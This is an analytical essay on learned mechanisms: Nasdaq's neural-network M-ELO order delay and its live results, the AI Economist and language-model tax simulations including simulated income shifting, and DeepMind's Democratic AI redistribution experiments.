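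The SEC's answer is convincing about individual orders, since nobody at Nasdaq looks at a fund's order and decides how long it should wait. It is less convincing about retraining. A random timer is unpredictable, but it draws from the same odds every day. Retraining changes how the system behaves, and Nasdaq selects the training data. When IEX revises the numbers in its formula, it files a public rule change. On the SEC's reading, Nasdaq can revise the corresponding numbers in its network every week, and the method still counts as established because each revision is finished before the market opens.

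The launch also showed that the rule's limits constrain an exchange's staff less firmly than they constrain the network. Nasdaq told traders that some stocks might return to the old 10-millisecond wait in the second half of May 2024 if the company was newly listed or had a corporate action, such as a merger or share split. The approved rule did not include a 10-millisecond wait. A longer wait for a few weeks probably did little harm, but the SEC had relied on the finding that Dynamic M-ELO "cannot operate outside of the static numerical ranges" in the rule.

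### Tests for bias

An exchange's rules may not discriminate unfairly between customers or brokers. A network can discriminate unfairly without being instructed to, if the waits it learns suit some firms better than others. Nasdaq therefore looked at simulated results for the firms behind more than 95% of M-ELO activity in early 2022. According to the SEC, every firm had better fill rates and mark-outs than under the fixed wait, and Nasdaq found no type or size of firm that benefited unreasonably more than the rest.

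Leuchtkafer asked how Nasdaq had chosen the activity it left out, since that activity might have differed from the rest. On September 6, 2023, Nasdaq replied that it had now tested the least active firms too. Their results varied more, but each would have had the same or a better fill rate. The SEC approved the order type the next day, which left outsiders no time to respond. It reported no mark-out results for the least active firms and described no bias test of its own.

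A more basic problem is that the mark-outs in the network's objective ignore the direction of price moves. For example, a fund that buys from fast traders might break even under the old wait because the price falls by 3 cents after half of its purchases and rises by 3 cents after the other half. If the price falls by 2 cents after every purchase under the new wait, the average move shrinks from 3 cents to 2, which counts as an improvement for both the fund and the fast traders under the objective. But the fund now loses 2 cents on every share, and the fast traders gain them.

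If Nasdaq had given gains and losses opposite signs, M-ELO traders who dealt with each other could not all have improved. The finding that everybody did better is therefore little evidence of fairness. A useful test would compare signed mark-outs for pension funds with those for fast traders, and would need to include fast traders who might arrive once the wait became shorter.

### Could a trader manipulate the wait?

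Nasdaq told the SEC that a single trader or small group would struggle to manipulate the system. One of its reasons was that the network responds to market-wide conditions in a stock rather than to the behaviour of particular participants or to activity in M-ELOs.

The part about M-ELO activity contradicts Nasdaq's description of the network in the same filing. Nasdaq says the influential inputs include the number of firms placing M-ELO sell orders, the median and largest trade sizes, and the number of resting M-ELO bids, which tends to shorten the wait. The largest trade size is particularly easy to change because one big trade can set it.

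Nasdaq may have meant that the network uses only totals and averages across all firms. One firm would find it hard to have much influence on these in a busy stock, but in a thinly traded one they may describe a single trader. The SEC put M-ELO trading in July 2023 at about $625 million a day across all stocks. If the 380 stocks in the training data still made up 67% of it, they averaged $1.1 million each a day. The other 5,877 stocks averaged about $35,000 each, which could easily be the business of one or two firms.

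An attempt at manipulation might go like this:

1. The wait in a quiet stock is 1.25 milliseconds. A fast trader can often tell half a millisecond ahead that the midpoint is about to fall, but her M-ELO sell orders become eligible too late to use that knowledge.
2. She places several small M-ELO bids and leaves them there through two of the network's half-minute updates. If the network responds as she hopes, it cuts the wait by half a millisecond each time, to 0.25.
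3. She cancels the bids. The next time she expects a fall, her sell order becomes eligible in time, and she sells to a fund at the old midpoint.

The SEC gave several reasons to doubt that anyone would try to manipulate the network. The network uses 142 inputs whose effects differ in size and direction. Many describe the whole market, and some cover several days. M-ELO made up only about 0.12% of US share trading by value, so the possible gains looked small compared with the cost. Nasdaq also promised to watch for manipulation.

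The most persuasive point is that the gains would be small. A trader who sold a stock's entire daily M-ELO volume at a price one basis point too high would make $3.50 in an average quiet stock and $110 in an average busy one. To earn much, she would need to do this in hundreds of stocks, and some of her bids would trade before she could cancel them. Even if she could make one basis point on every dollar of M-ELO trading, which is impossible, she would earn about $62,000 a day.

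The number of inputs protects the system less than it might seem to, because a manipulator only needs to make a short wait more likely, not predict it exactly. To answer its critics, Nasdaq published estimates of whether each input tends to lengthen or shorten the wait, which would help her choose what to try. She could also experiment by changing her own orders and timing how soon they trade. Retraining would make some of what she learned out of date, but Nasdaq told the SEC that the system's behaviour should not change dramatically from week to week.

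The limits on the wait would contain the damage. Nobody could change the wait by more than 2.25 milliseconds in normal conditions, and going from the longest to the shortest takes five updates.

The hand-written rule for sudden shocks depends only on how far the midpoint has moved in the past three seconds, so complexity does not protect it from manipulation. In a thinly traded stock, a single new bid on any exchange can raise the midpoint, as Kenny's one-contract bids did in the options market. A large enough move would set the wait to 12 milliseconds for every M-ELO still waiting in that stock. A trader whose own order had already finished its wait would briefly face less competition, though this gain seems small compared with the risk of a spoofing charge.

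A trader can also profit from short waits without causing them. By timing her own small orders, she can estimate the current wait and trade on her predictions only when it is short. This strategy adapts to the rule without tampering with its inputs, and the SEC's findings on manipulation do not cover it.

### The first live results

March 2024 was the last full month of the fixed wait. By the end of May, the network controlled every stock. Nasdaq's monthly reports show lower fill rates for orders of every size:

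| Shares in the order | Fill rate, March 2024 | Fill rate, May 2024 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 86.0% | 80.0% | −7.0% |
| 101–250 | 70.6% | 65.3% | −7.5% |
| 251–500 | 62.6% | 59.5% | −5.0% |
| 501–1,000 | 51.2% | 47.1% | −8.0% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 41.3% | 36.5% | −11.6% |
| 2,001–5,000 | 26.3% | 24.5% | −6.8% |
| Over 5,000 | 10.9% | 10.3% | −5.5% |

May's fill rates were also lower than February's in every row. The simulation had predicted a relative increase of 20.3%.

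Mark-outs for the passive side of each trade, apparently in basis points, mostly got worse as well. Here a negative number means that the price moved against the passive trader:

| Shares in the trade | Mark-out, March 2024 | Mark-out, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 101–200 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 201–300 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 301–400 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 401–500 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 501–600 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
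| 601–1,000 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Over 1,000 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

Results got worse for six of the eight sizes, stayed the same for one and improved for the smallest. The changes are small, and rounding makes them uncertain. A move from −0.1 to −0.2 could be a real change of anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.2. At the July 2023 volume, a loss of 0.1 basis points on every trade would cost passive traders about $6,200 a day, and the traders on the other side would gain the same amount.

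Nasdaq's chief executive, Adena Friedman, gave a much more favorable account on July 25, 2024. Basar reports that she told investors Dynamic M-ELO volumes had risen by 20% and fill rates had improved by 20%. She also said that customers got "a higher fill rate in size", meaning for large quantities.

The two accounts could both be accurate if they measure different things. The network's objective pools all submitted shares, whereas the monthly table separates orders by size. The pooled fill rate can rise while the rate for every order size falls, if traders shift toward small orders, which fill more easily. Suppose that in March, 20% of shares came in orders of 1,001–2,000 and 80% in orders of more than 5,000. The pooled rate would be 0.2 × 41.3% + 0.8 × 10.9% = 17.0%. If the split changed to 40% and 60% in May, the pooled rate would be 0.4 × 36.5% + 0.6 × 10.3% = 20.8%, a relative increase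 of 22%.

That could explain a better overall rate but not a better rate for large orders, because that rate fell in May like all the others. Friedman may have been referring to later months or using a different baseline, such as a simulation of how the same orders would have fared under the old wait.

The mark-outs in the monthly report also differ from those in the objective, because they show gains and losses for one side of the trade. As in the example of the fund and the fast traders, the network could improve on its own measure while the passive side's results got worse. The published figures suggest that passive traders, whom M-ELO is supposed to protect, were doing slightly worse, but they don't prove that the network failed at the task Nasdaq set it.

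Nasdaq had promised the SEC monthly statistics on how often the waits changed in busy and quiet stocks, but left them out of the May report. Leuchtkafer kept writing to the SEC after the launch, and the SEC's list of comments includes seven letters from Leuchtkafer between June 2024 and January 2025. It includes none from Nasdaq after September 6, 2023, but the SEC had already decided the case before Leuchtkafer sent those seven letters.

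### Why fill rates might have fallen

Poor results in stocks the network was not trained on may have contributed to the 7% fall in M-ELO trades, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Nasdaq trained the network on 380 stocks and then used it on thousands of others, many of which rarely trade. But those 380 made up about two-thirds of M-ELO volume. If their fill rates had risen by the predicted 20.3% and traders had sent the same orders as before, the other stocks would have had to lose about 62% of their trades to bring the total down by 7%.

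The simulator is more likely to be at fault. In its tests, waits chosen at random from the permitted range raised fill rates by roughly 22%, slightly more than the network did, so most of the predicted increase seems to have come from shortening the wait rather than from the network's choices. A shorter wait alone also seems unlikely to reduce fill rates, because if traders send the same orders, each order has more time to find a match before its owner cancels it. Early matches may leave a few later orders unmatched, but a fall in all seven rows suggests that the orders themselves had changed, which the simulator did not allow for.

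Changed behaviour would also explain how volume and fill rates could move in opposite directions. If M-ELO volume rose by 20%, as Friedman said, and fill rates fell by about 7%, traders must have sent around 29% more shares, since 1.20 / 0.93 = 1.29. This need not be bad for them, because a broker who knows M-ELO has become faster may try it more often, cancel sooner, and still end up with more trades at the midpoint.

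A return of fast traders might also explain these figures. They would send many orders, cancel most of them, and trade mainly when the price was about to move against the other side. But the monthly reports do not identify who traded, and neither they nor the SEC's file documents anyone gaming the network. On this evidence, Dynamic M-ELO is one of the rules that underperformed, at least in its first weeks and on the published measures.

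The market might have changed instead. A general rise in volatility is an unlikely cause, because the VIX, a common index of expected share-price volatility, ranged from about 12 to 16 in both March and May. But we can learn little from the index about individual stocks or competition from other exchanges.

The choice of months is also a problem because the last and largest group of stocks did not switch until around the middle of May. If the May report covers all M-ELO orders, some of its data come from the old rule, and the network's effect could be larger than the tables suggest. If it covers only stocks that had switched, the two months cover different sets of stocks. Either way, comparing one month with another can't distinguish the effects of a bad simulator from those of changed behaviour or a changed market.

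Nasdaq could make more progress by running the real orders from late May through its simulator, using the waits the network chose at the time. If the simulated fill rates agreed with the real ones, the part of the simulator that matches orders would be sound, and the error would lie in its assumptions about which orders traders send and how long they leave them open.

### A test based on the staggered launch

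Nasdaq switched stocks over in groups by ticker symbol, starting with a test group on April 15, 2024, followed by tickers W to Z, T to V, M to S and A to L. Since a company's ticker has little to do with how its shares trade that month, the order was close to random. *Doubly Robust Adaptive Conformal Inference for Causal Effects Under Temporal Dependence* (Koukorinis and Silva, 2026) used this order to compare stocks that had already switched with stocks that had not.

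Their main equation is

Y(i,t) = α(i) + λ(t) + δ × Post(i,t) + ε(i,t).

Y is the outcome for stock i on day t. α removes lasting differences between stocks, and λ removes anything that affects all stocks on the same day. Post is 1 once the stock has switched and 0 before, ε is random variation, and δ is the estimated effect of the switch. This model accounts for market-wide changes much better than comparing March with May.

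Koukorinis and Silva applied it to about 9,700 stocks from January 2023 to January 2025. After the switch, the share of volume that traded against hidden orders rose by 3.6 percentage points, and the number of trades against displayed orders fell by 3.6%. The share of trades in odd lots, usually fewer than 100 shares, fell by 2.3 percentage points. Koukorinis and Silva suggest that faster matching at the midpoint drew orders away from displayed markets.

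The size of the first result, an increase of 3.6 percentage points, is hard to believe. M-ELO handled about 0.12% of all US share trading in 2023. Even if half of all US share trading took place off the exchanges, M-ELO's share of exchange volume would be only 0.24%, a fifteenth of the estimated increase. M-ELO may have a larger share in some thinly traded stocks, but it would have to grow enormously to add 3.6 points on average.

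The estimates also vary widely with the method. Two alternative methods give increases in hidden trading of 10.5 and 11.6 points, while a model that estimates a separate effect for each stock gives an average of 1.2. Koukorinis and Silva also found a significant effect on displayed trades in a placebo test, where there should have been none, and advise caution about that result. They also acknowledge that orders may have moved between stocks or exchanges during the launch, which would have affected the stocks that had not yet switched.

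Their outcomes describe trading in each stock as a whole, so they can't show whether M-ELO orders filled more often or had better mark-outs. The staggered launch could still provide part of the answer, because Nasdaq publishes weekly counts of M-ELO shares and trades in each stock. An outsider could use them to test whether M-ELO volume rose when each group switched. Testing fill rates and mark-outs the same way would require Nasdaq's own records of the orders that never traded and who sent them.

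## A learned tax schedule and simulated taxpayers who avoid it

Nasdaq's simulator replayed old orders, so nobody in it could react to a new waiting time. In the AI Economist, a research project at the software company Salesforce, a learning system called the planner learns to set income tax rates while simulated taxpayers learn how best to earn a living under them. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) described the method and tried one of its tax schedules on paid human players. A paper with the same title in the journal Science Advances (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) added more simulations and a better comparison with tax theory.

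### An economy of wood and stone

The economy is a small grid on which, in the main version, four agents walk about collecting wood and stone. They can trade these materials for coins or use one unit of each to build a house, which earns coins. Agents differ in skill. In the 2020 version, a house earned the least skilled agent 11.3 coins and the most skilled 22.2. Moving, gathering, trading and building all cost labour, and each agent learns to maximise

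utility = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) − L,

where C is its coins, L is its total labour, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. Nobody assigned the agents jobs, but the less skilled ones learned to gather and sell materials and the most skilled learned to buy them and build.

A game has ten tax periods. At the start of each, the planner picks a marginal rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. A marginal rate applies only to the income inside its bracket. The bracket boundaries are those of the US federal income tax, with one coin equal to $1,000. At the end of the period, the planner collects the tax and divides it equally among the agents. The planner can see what the agents own and earn, but not how skilled they are.

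The planner's main objective is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is

1 − Gini × N/(N − 1),

where N is the number of agents and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same number of coins and 0 if one agent has them all.

### Training both sides

The planner and the agents learn at the same time, which makes training unstable because the tax rates affect how the agents should behave and their behaviour affects which rates are best. The risk is greatest early in training, when unskilled agents work hard, earn little and lose much of it to taxes that the planner is still choosing almost at random. The agents can then learn to do nothing, and the planner can learn little about taxes from agents that never work.

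Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulties gradually. In the 2022 version, the agents first trained for 50 million steps without taxes, while the penalty for working rose slowly to its full level. The researchers then added taxes, with a cap on the top rate that also rose slowly. They gave the planner a bonus for randomness (*entropy regularisation*) and reduced it over time, so that the agents experienced many tax schedules before the planner began to optimise. When the researchers withdrew the bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve, partly because the agents had not yet learned to respond sensibly.

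### The comparison with Saez

The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. For an economy with a single period, it gives the best marginal rate at income z as

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)e(z)).

G(z) is the weight society puts on extra money for people who earn more than z, and a(z) describes how incomes are spread around and above z. The elasticity e(z) measures how strongly people's incomes respond to the share they keep. If G is 0.4 and a is 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 26%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 9%.

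In a one-period economy that satisfied Saez's assumptions, the learned planner set almost the same rates as his formula. In the trading economy, the two sets of rates diverged. A standard regression estimated the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to trade. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rises, the top builder buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the poorest agents earn less, although their own incomes are far below that bracket. The formula assumes that taxpayers don't affect each other in this way.

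In 2020 the learned planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula. Compared with a free market without taxes, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, making the product of the two about 31% higher. The formula in the 2020 study used an elasticity estimated by regression. The 2022 study instead used a search to find the elasticity at which the formula performed best, and the planner's lead was then about 12% with four agents and 8.6% with ten. The better-tuned formula may explain part of the drop.

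Saez's formula was also not designed to maximise equality times productivity. With ten agents, the ordinary US schedule often beat it on that measure, and in one of the six economies the learned planner's lead over the US schedule was not statistically significant. On a second objective, which gave more weight to the utilities of poorer agents, the learned planner beat Saez's formula by about 8% with four agents and 2% with ten.

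### Shifting income between periods

US federal income tax rates rise with income, but the learned schedule in the four-agent economy had its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and much lower rates between 160 and 510. That gave high earners a reason to earn unevenly over time.

Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins in each period and 10% on anything above that, and an agent can earn 200 coins over two periods. The last column shows the same choice with the two rates reversed.

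| | Income in period 1 | Income in period 2 | Tax with falling rates (40%, then 10%) | Tax with rising rates (10%, then 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 | 100 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Alternating | 200 | 0 | 50 + 0 = 50 | 50 + 0 = 50 |

With falling rates, the alternating agent pays the 40% rate on only one lot of 100 coins and saves 30 coins. With rising rates, alternating costs an extra 30 coins.

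The agents learned to do this on their own. In one game from the 2020 study, the most skilled agent's income swung widely from period to period, and the agent paid less tax than it would have on a steady income with the same average. The 2022 study found the same behaviour across many games under both the learned schedule and the Saez schedule, whose rates mostly fall as income rises, but not under the US rates, which rise with income. The agents could not hide income, so this was avoidance rather than evasion. The strategy relies on the same weakness as the account swaps in the options market, where each quarter was judged separately.

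These agents lose little utility by avoiding tax because the utility formula subtracts labour in proportion to the amount worked. It subtracts no more for two periods' work done in one period than for the same work spread over two. Real people would tire, though many can change when they are paid without changing when they work.

The other agents bear the cost. Suppose three of them earn 20 coins each per period under the falling rates. If the high earner has a steady income, it ends up with 152 coins after tax and redistribution, and the others with 56 each. If its income alternates, it ends up with 174.5 and the others with 48.5 each. The total is 320 either way, but equality falls from 0.70 to 0.61 and the planner's score from 224 to 194.

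This kind of avoidance therefore affects the planner's objective, and a planner that trains alongside avoiders can weigh the loss against the benefits of a low rate on high earners. The log-based system in the surcharge example could not do that. In the 2022 simulations, the learned planner lost more revenue as income shifting increased, but it still collected more than the other tax systems. It could not directly remove the opportunity to shift income, because it controlled only the rates. A tax on average income over the two periods would charge the agent in the example 80 coins in both cases.

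### Paid players

For the human trial, Zheng and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Groups of four played four five-minute games, one under each tax system, in random order. The systems were no tax, US rates, average rates from the Saez formula and a fixed schedule chosen from those the planner had learned. Players were paid $5 plus a bonus that depended on their after-tax coins and their labour. They received an average of $11.26 for about half an hour.

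The game was simpler than the simulation, and only building counted as labour. Players couldn't trade, because the researchers found no trading screen that was easy enough to use. People produced much less than the trained agents, so the researchers divided the tax bracket boundaries by three to keep every bracket in use.

The first batch had 58 participants and 57 games, and the second had 57 participants and 68 games. In the first, the learned schedule did about as well as Saez's on equality times productivity and significantly better than no tax. In the second, it did significantly better than all three alternatives on a different measure, which weighted players' utilities towards those with the fewest coins. These results are respectable for tax rates that nobody had fitted to human behaviour, but the 16% lead over Saez did not reappear on the score the planner had trained for.

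The trial could not have tested the schedule's full advantage in the simulation, since part of it came from trade. The researchers dropped 14 of the 125 games because the players together produced fewer than 1,000 coins, which suggested bad connections or inactive players. Production is half of the score, so this rule could also have removed games in which a tax discouraged people from working.

Unlike the trained agents, people blocked each other's access to wood and stone, and some trapped rivals in corners. The agents had learned not to waste effort on this, perhaps because they could profit from trading with their neighbours. Although blocking is unrelated to tax, it reduces the income available to tax.

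Zheng and colleagues do not address income shifting when they discuss these differences. The screen showed players how many more houses they could profitably build in the current tax period, which helped them respond to the rates but encouraged them to think about one period at a time. Letting people play for longer, without this hint, would better test whether they learn to avoid tax as the agents did.

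### What the planner's score leaves out

Equality times productivity sounds like a balance between two goals, but the definitions above simplify to something less familiar. For four agents, ranked from poorest to richest, the product equals

2x₁ + (4/3)x₂ + (2/3)x₃ + 0x₄,

where x₁ to x₄ are their coins. An extra coin for the poorest agent adds 2 to the score, and an extra coin for the richest adds nothing. The planner could destroy some of the richest agent's coins without lowering its score, as long as that agent stayed the richest. High earners' work counts only when tax or trade passes some of the proceeds to others. One can defend such a strong preference for the poor, but few people would guess it from the word "productivity".

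The score also leaves out labour. Two economies with the same distribution of coins get the same score even if everyone in one of them works twice as long. The second objective in the 2022 study avoids this problem because it adds up utilities, which account for labour.

The participant model raises a different problem, because the designers decided what the simulated taxpayers want and which actions are open to them. Zheng and colleagues write that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because the taxpayers adapt to each policy. The simulated taxpayers do adapt, but they cannot set up companies, move abroad or delay a bonus. Rawat calls the result "suggestive rather than decisive" because the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on the exclusion of responses like these.

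A schedule that suits one set of learners may also fail with another. The 2022 study compared learned schedules across twelve settings (six economies, each with two objectives). Schedules from repeated runs in the same setting typically differed by the equivalent of 6 percentage points in every bracket, and those from different settings by 22 points. In four of the economies, water kept some of the ten agents from reaching the wood. The planner taxed incomes between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84 when the two most skilled agents could reach the wood, and at higher rates when they could not. Zheng and colleagues rightly see this as evidence that the method adapts, but it also means that a government would need to know which simulated economy resembles its own. Salesforce called the simulator results "a solid indication" that AI-designed policies are more effective than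 traditional methods, whereas the article describes them as a first step that is not ready for use.

Larger simulations have not removed this dependence. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes TaxAI, a simulation in which households and a government both learn, and the government can tax income, wealth and consumption. According to Rawat, TaxAI can simulate ten thousand households with parameters based on US data, and the households also learned to avoid tax. A later planner trained in TaxAI achieved a fourfold gain in GDP per head over Saez's formula and a nineteenfold improvement over 2022 US rates. Changing income tax rates would not make a real economy nineteen times better, so gains of this size suggest that the simulated households respond to tax very differently from people.

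### Taxpayers made from language models

Because reinforcement-learning agents start out knowing nothing about human life, some researchers have replaced them with language models trained on text that people wrote. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1, a small open model, plays 100 American workers. The researchers drew the workers' skills from census data and gave each worker a persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. Each worker chooses how many hours to work a week, from 0 to 100. The same model plays the planner, which can move each of seven tax rates by up to 20 points at the start of a tax year. The model's weights never change, and the planner learns only from past results that the researchers' program adds to its prompts.

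The planner's schedule raised social welfare by 93% over current US rates. The researchers then searched for better rates close to that schedule, as a substitute for the Saez formula, and the gain rose to 114%. The Saez approach also outperformed the planner in a simpler test with three brackets, although according to the paper's summary the planner improves on it.

In this test, the language model also judges whether each worker is satisfied with the tax system, and a penalty for dissatisfaction can halve a worker's utility. Changing a worker from dissatisfied to satisfied could then double that worker's utility, so changes in these judgments alone could account for most of the 93% gain. To the extent that they do, the planner has learned which taxes a language model judges satisfactory when it plays an entrepreneur or a teacher.

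Prompts also guide the workers' choice of hours, so it isn't a free imitation of people either. One sample prompt includes the statement that working less reduced the worker's utility, so the worker needs to work more. A worker who follows such advice moves towards the best response that economic theory assumes, and the persona has little effect on the choice.

These workers also have no way to avoid tax except to work less. Their income is skill times hours, and the planner sees all of it. Alternating between high and low income can't help them either. In the AI Economist, agents save their coins and their utility depends on the total, but in *LLM Economist*, each step's utility depends only on that step's income and hours, so a worker does best by repeating the best hours for a single step. The absence of income shifting therefore follows from the design and is not evidence of whether language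 models would try it.

Some of the workers exploited the system when they could choose the planner. In a version with three workers and regular elections, two of them formed a coalition without being programmed to do so. They repeatedly voted each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility.

In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) used another language model to simulate 50 households over 120 months. They used the AI Economist's objective, measuring productivity as average wealth. Their planner did better in the long run than US rates, the Saez formula and a free market. These households choose only how much to work and spend, so they can't shift or hide income either. The free market had low productivity in this simulation but the highest in the AI Economist. The two models of taxpayers therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether tax and redistribution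 make an economy more or less productive.

Newer projects try to tie simulated households more closely to real ones. *AgentEconomist* (2026) combines language-model reasoning with empirical data in an economy that also has firms and a bank, and is designed to produce plausible responses to new policies such as a universal basic income. *S²-MAS* (2026) uses a real reform, China's October 2018 income tax cut, which raised the monthly tax-free allowance from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan. It simulates 1,060 real urban households with and without the cut and compares their spending and saving. This is a better kind of test, although the researchers have not shown that the model was developed without these households' records. The test also does not cover tax avoidance.

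None of these studies shows that language-model populations avoid tax as people do. A direct test would use a past reform whose effect on avoidance is known and let the simulated taxpayers choose when to receive income and what to report. Even if they reproduced that effect, imitation may be the wrong method. Rawat cites the review *Deep mechanism design*, which warns that models built by imitating people are not robust against strategic opponents who expect to be modelled. Wealthy taxpayers with good advisers fit that description, and their schemes for avoiding a new tax may not appear in any text written before it.

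Language models can also search for such schemes directly. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes earlier work that treats tax law like software under test and uses a language model to point out possible inconsistencies. It notes that avoidance schemes evolve and even the best detection methods have difficulty keeping up. A planner could be trained against a model that looks for loopholes in each proposed schedule, but the simulation would have to include the companies, contracts and payment dates that real loopholes depend on.

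## Redistribution rules trained on the votes of human players

The designers of the tax simulations decided what the taxpayers wanted and what counted as a good result. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind tried to learn both from real people. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), they trained a network to divide money among the players of an investment game. Its objective was to win the players' votes against a rule that people had written.

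### A game of shared investment

Four people play together. At the start of each round, the *head player* receives 10 coins and the three *tail players* receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the group. The computer assigns these roles at random, and the amounts stay the same throughout. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players. Coins count towards a payment of up to £8.

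The network had three main rivals. The *strict egalitarian* rule divides the fund equally. The *libertarian* rule returns 1.6 times what each player put in. The *liberal egalitarian* rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their coins that players contributed, so player i receives

1.6 × C × (cᵢ/eᵢ) / Σ(cⱼ/eⱼ),

where c is a player's contribution, e is the number of coins the player started with, and C is the total contribution.

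Suppose the head player has 10 coins and contributes 5. Two of the tail players contribute all 4 of their coins, and the third contributes nothing. The 13 coins in the fund grow to 20.8, and the players end the round with these amounts, including what they kept:

| Player | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head player, contributes 5 of 10 | 10.2 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
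| Two tail players, contribute 4 of 4 | 5.2 each | 6.4 each | 8.3 each |
| Third tail player, contributes 0 of 4 | 9.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, the tail player who contributed nothing does much better than the two who contributed everything. Players get back only 0.4 coins for each coin they put in the fund. Real players learned this, and their contributions fell over ten rounds. The libertarian rule removes the reward for free riding but leaves the head player far ahead.

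The liberal egalitarian rule has a different weakness, which is that it can leave the head player worse off for contributing. The head player ends this round with 9.2 coins but would have had 10 by contributing nothing, and would have got back only 9.6 by contributing all 10. In the experiments, tail players quickly learned to contribute more under this rule, but head players did not, and they contributed less when the others were poorer. To win votes, a rule therefore has to please the tail players, who cast three of the four votes, without losing the contributions of the head player, who has the most coins.

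### Learning from predicted votes

Training took about ten million simulated games, far more than people could play. Koster and colleagues therefore trained another network to imitate human players, using about 4,800 pilot games of ten rounds each. This network predicts how many coins a player will contribute next, based on what all four players had, contributed and received in the rounds so far.

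A simple formula predicts the votes. The chance that a player prefers rule A to rule B is

1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d)),

where d is the player's total payout from the fund under A minus the total under B, divided by the player's coins per round. In the pilot games, this relative payout predicted votes better than anything else the researchers tried.

The formula affects which payouts the network learns to produce. If tail players have 2 coins each, an extra coin for one of them adds 0.5 to d, but an extra coin for the head player adds only 0.1. The formula also ignores the coins that players keep. A tail player who contributes 4 coins and gets 4 back is no richer than one who keeps all 4, but her d is higher by 1, which would raise her predicted chance of voting for the rule from 50% to 80%. In principle, the network could gain predicted votes by getting people to pass their money through the fund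 without making them better off, so real votes from new players were an essential check.

The network that sets the rule receives each player's coins and contribution for the current round and divides the fund into four shares. Koster and colleagues gave it no memory, which made its behaviour easier to describe. During training it competed for votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among the hand-written rules.

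The learned rule also rewards players for the fraction they contribute, but it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. If the head player in the example had contributed 2 coins instead of 5, the liberal egalitarian rule would still have paid out 1.5 coins, while the learned rule would have paid almost nothing.

### What new players chose

Koster and colleagues then recruited 2,508 new people. Each group played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under an alternative rule, in random order, and then voted for one of the two. The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule.

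After the vote, each group played four more rounds for money. The chance of playing under each rule equalled its share of the group's votes, so each vote raised the chosen rule's chance by 25 percentage points. Nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less, which made the vote incentive compatible.

The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), breaks down the closest contest by endowment and gives the simulated players' predictions:

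| Coins per round (head, tails) | Predicted vote for the learned rule | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

(These votes add up to 951 of 1,768, or 53.8%, but the article gives 951 of 1,744.) The simulation predicted that the learned rule would win narrowly in every condition. Real players favored it by a large margin when endowments were equal, but most voted against it when inequality was greatest. The model was good enough to produce a popular rule but did not predict the conditions under which the rule would be popular.

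The researchers trained a second network on less realistic simulated players, who knew the rule exactly and adjusted their contributions to earn more. When endowments were unequal, this network learned to pay mainly the tail players. Real head players soon stopped contributing, which left even the tail players worse off. Of 736 new players, 57.2% preferred the rule trained on imitations of people, though the two rules were about equally popular in groups with equal endowments.

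The learned rule also beat human rule-setters. Koster and colleagues trained 61 former players as referees for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. In groups where the tail players had 4 coins each, 62.4% of voters preferred the network. The human referees were less willing to give the head player a low payout, and they gave tail players too little credit for contributing most of what they had.

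### HCMD-zero and the stale player model

The Lucas critique applies to these simulated players too, because they imitate people who played under older rules. The pilot games for Democratic AI included some played under early versions of the learned rule, which reduced the problem. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, made the collection of new data a regular part of training. They started with an untrained network and repeated three steps:

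1. New groups of people play two ten-round games under the current rule and vote for the game they preferred.
2. The researchers retrain the model of players' contributions and votes on all the data so far.
3. The network trains against copies of itself to win the votes of the simulated players.

Both games in step 1 use the same rule, so any difference between them comes from how people happened to play. The votes still show which kinds of game people like, and the network can learn to produce more of them without a hand-written rival to train against.

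The researchers limited training to 2,000 updates between recruitments so that the rule would not move too far from those that people had already played under. A lower limit would have kept the player model more reliable but required more rounds of recruitment. The final stage had 10,000 updates. Over seven rounds, 1,656 people took part, and the study cost about $40,000.

Older player models predicted later behaviour less well. On contributions from the fourth round of recruitment, the model trained on the first two rounds had an error about 23% higher than the model trained on all four. Adding the third round reduced the gap to about 14%. Balaguer and colleagues attribute this to changes in behaviour, but the newest model also had more data, a larger network and training examples from the fourth round itself. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the error came from the older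 models being out of date.

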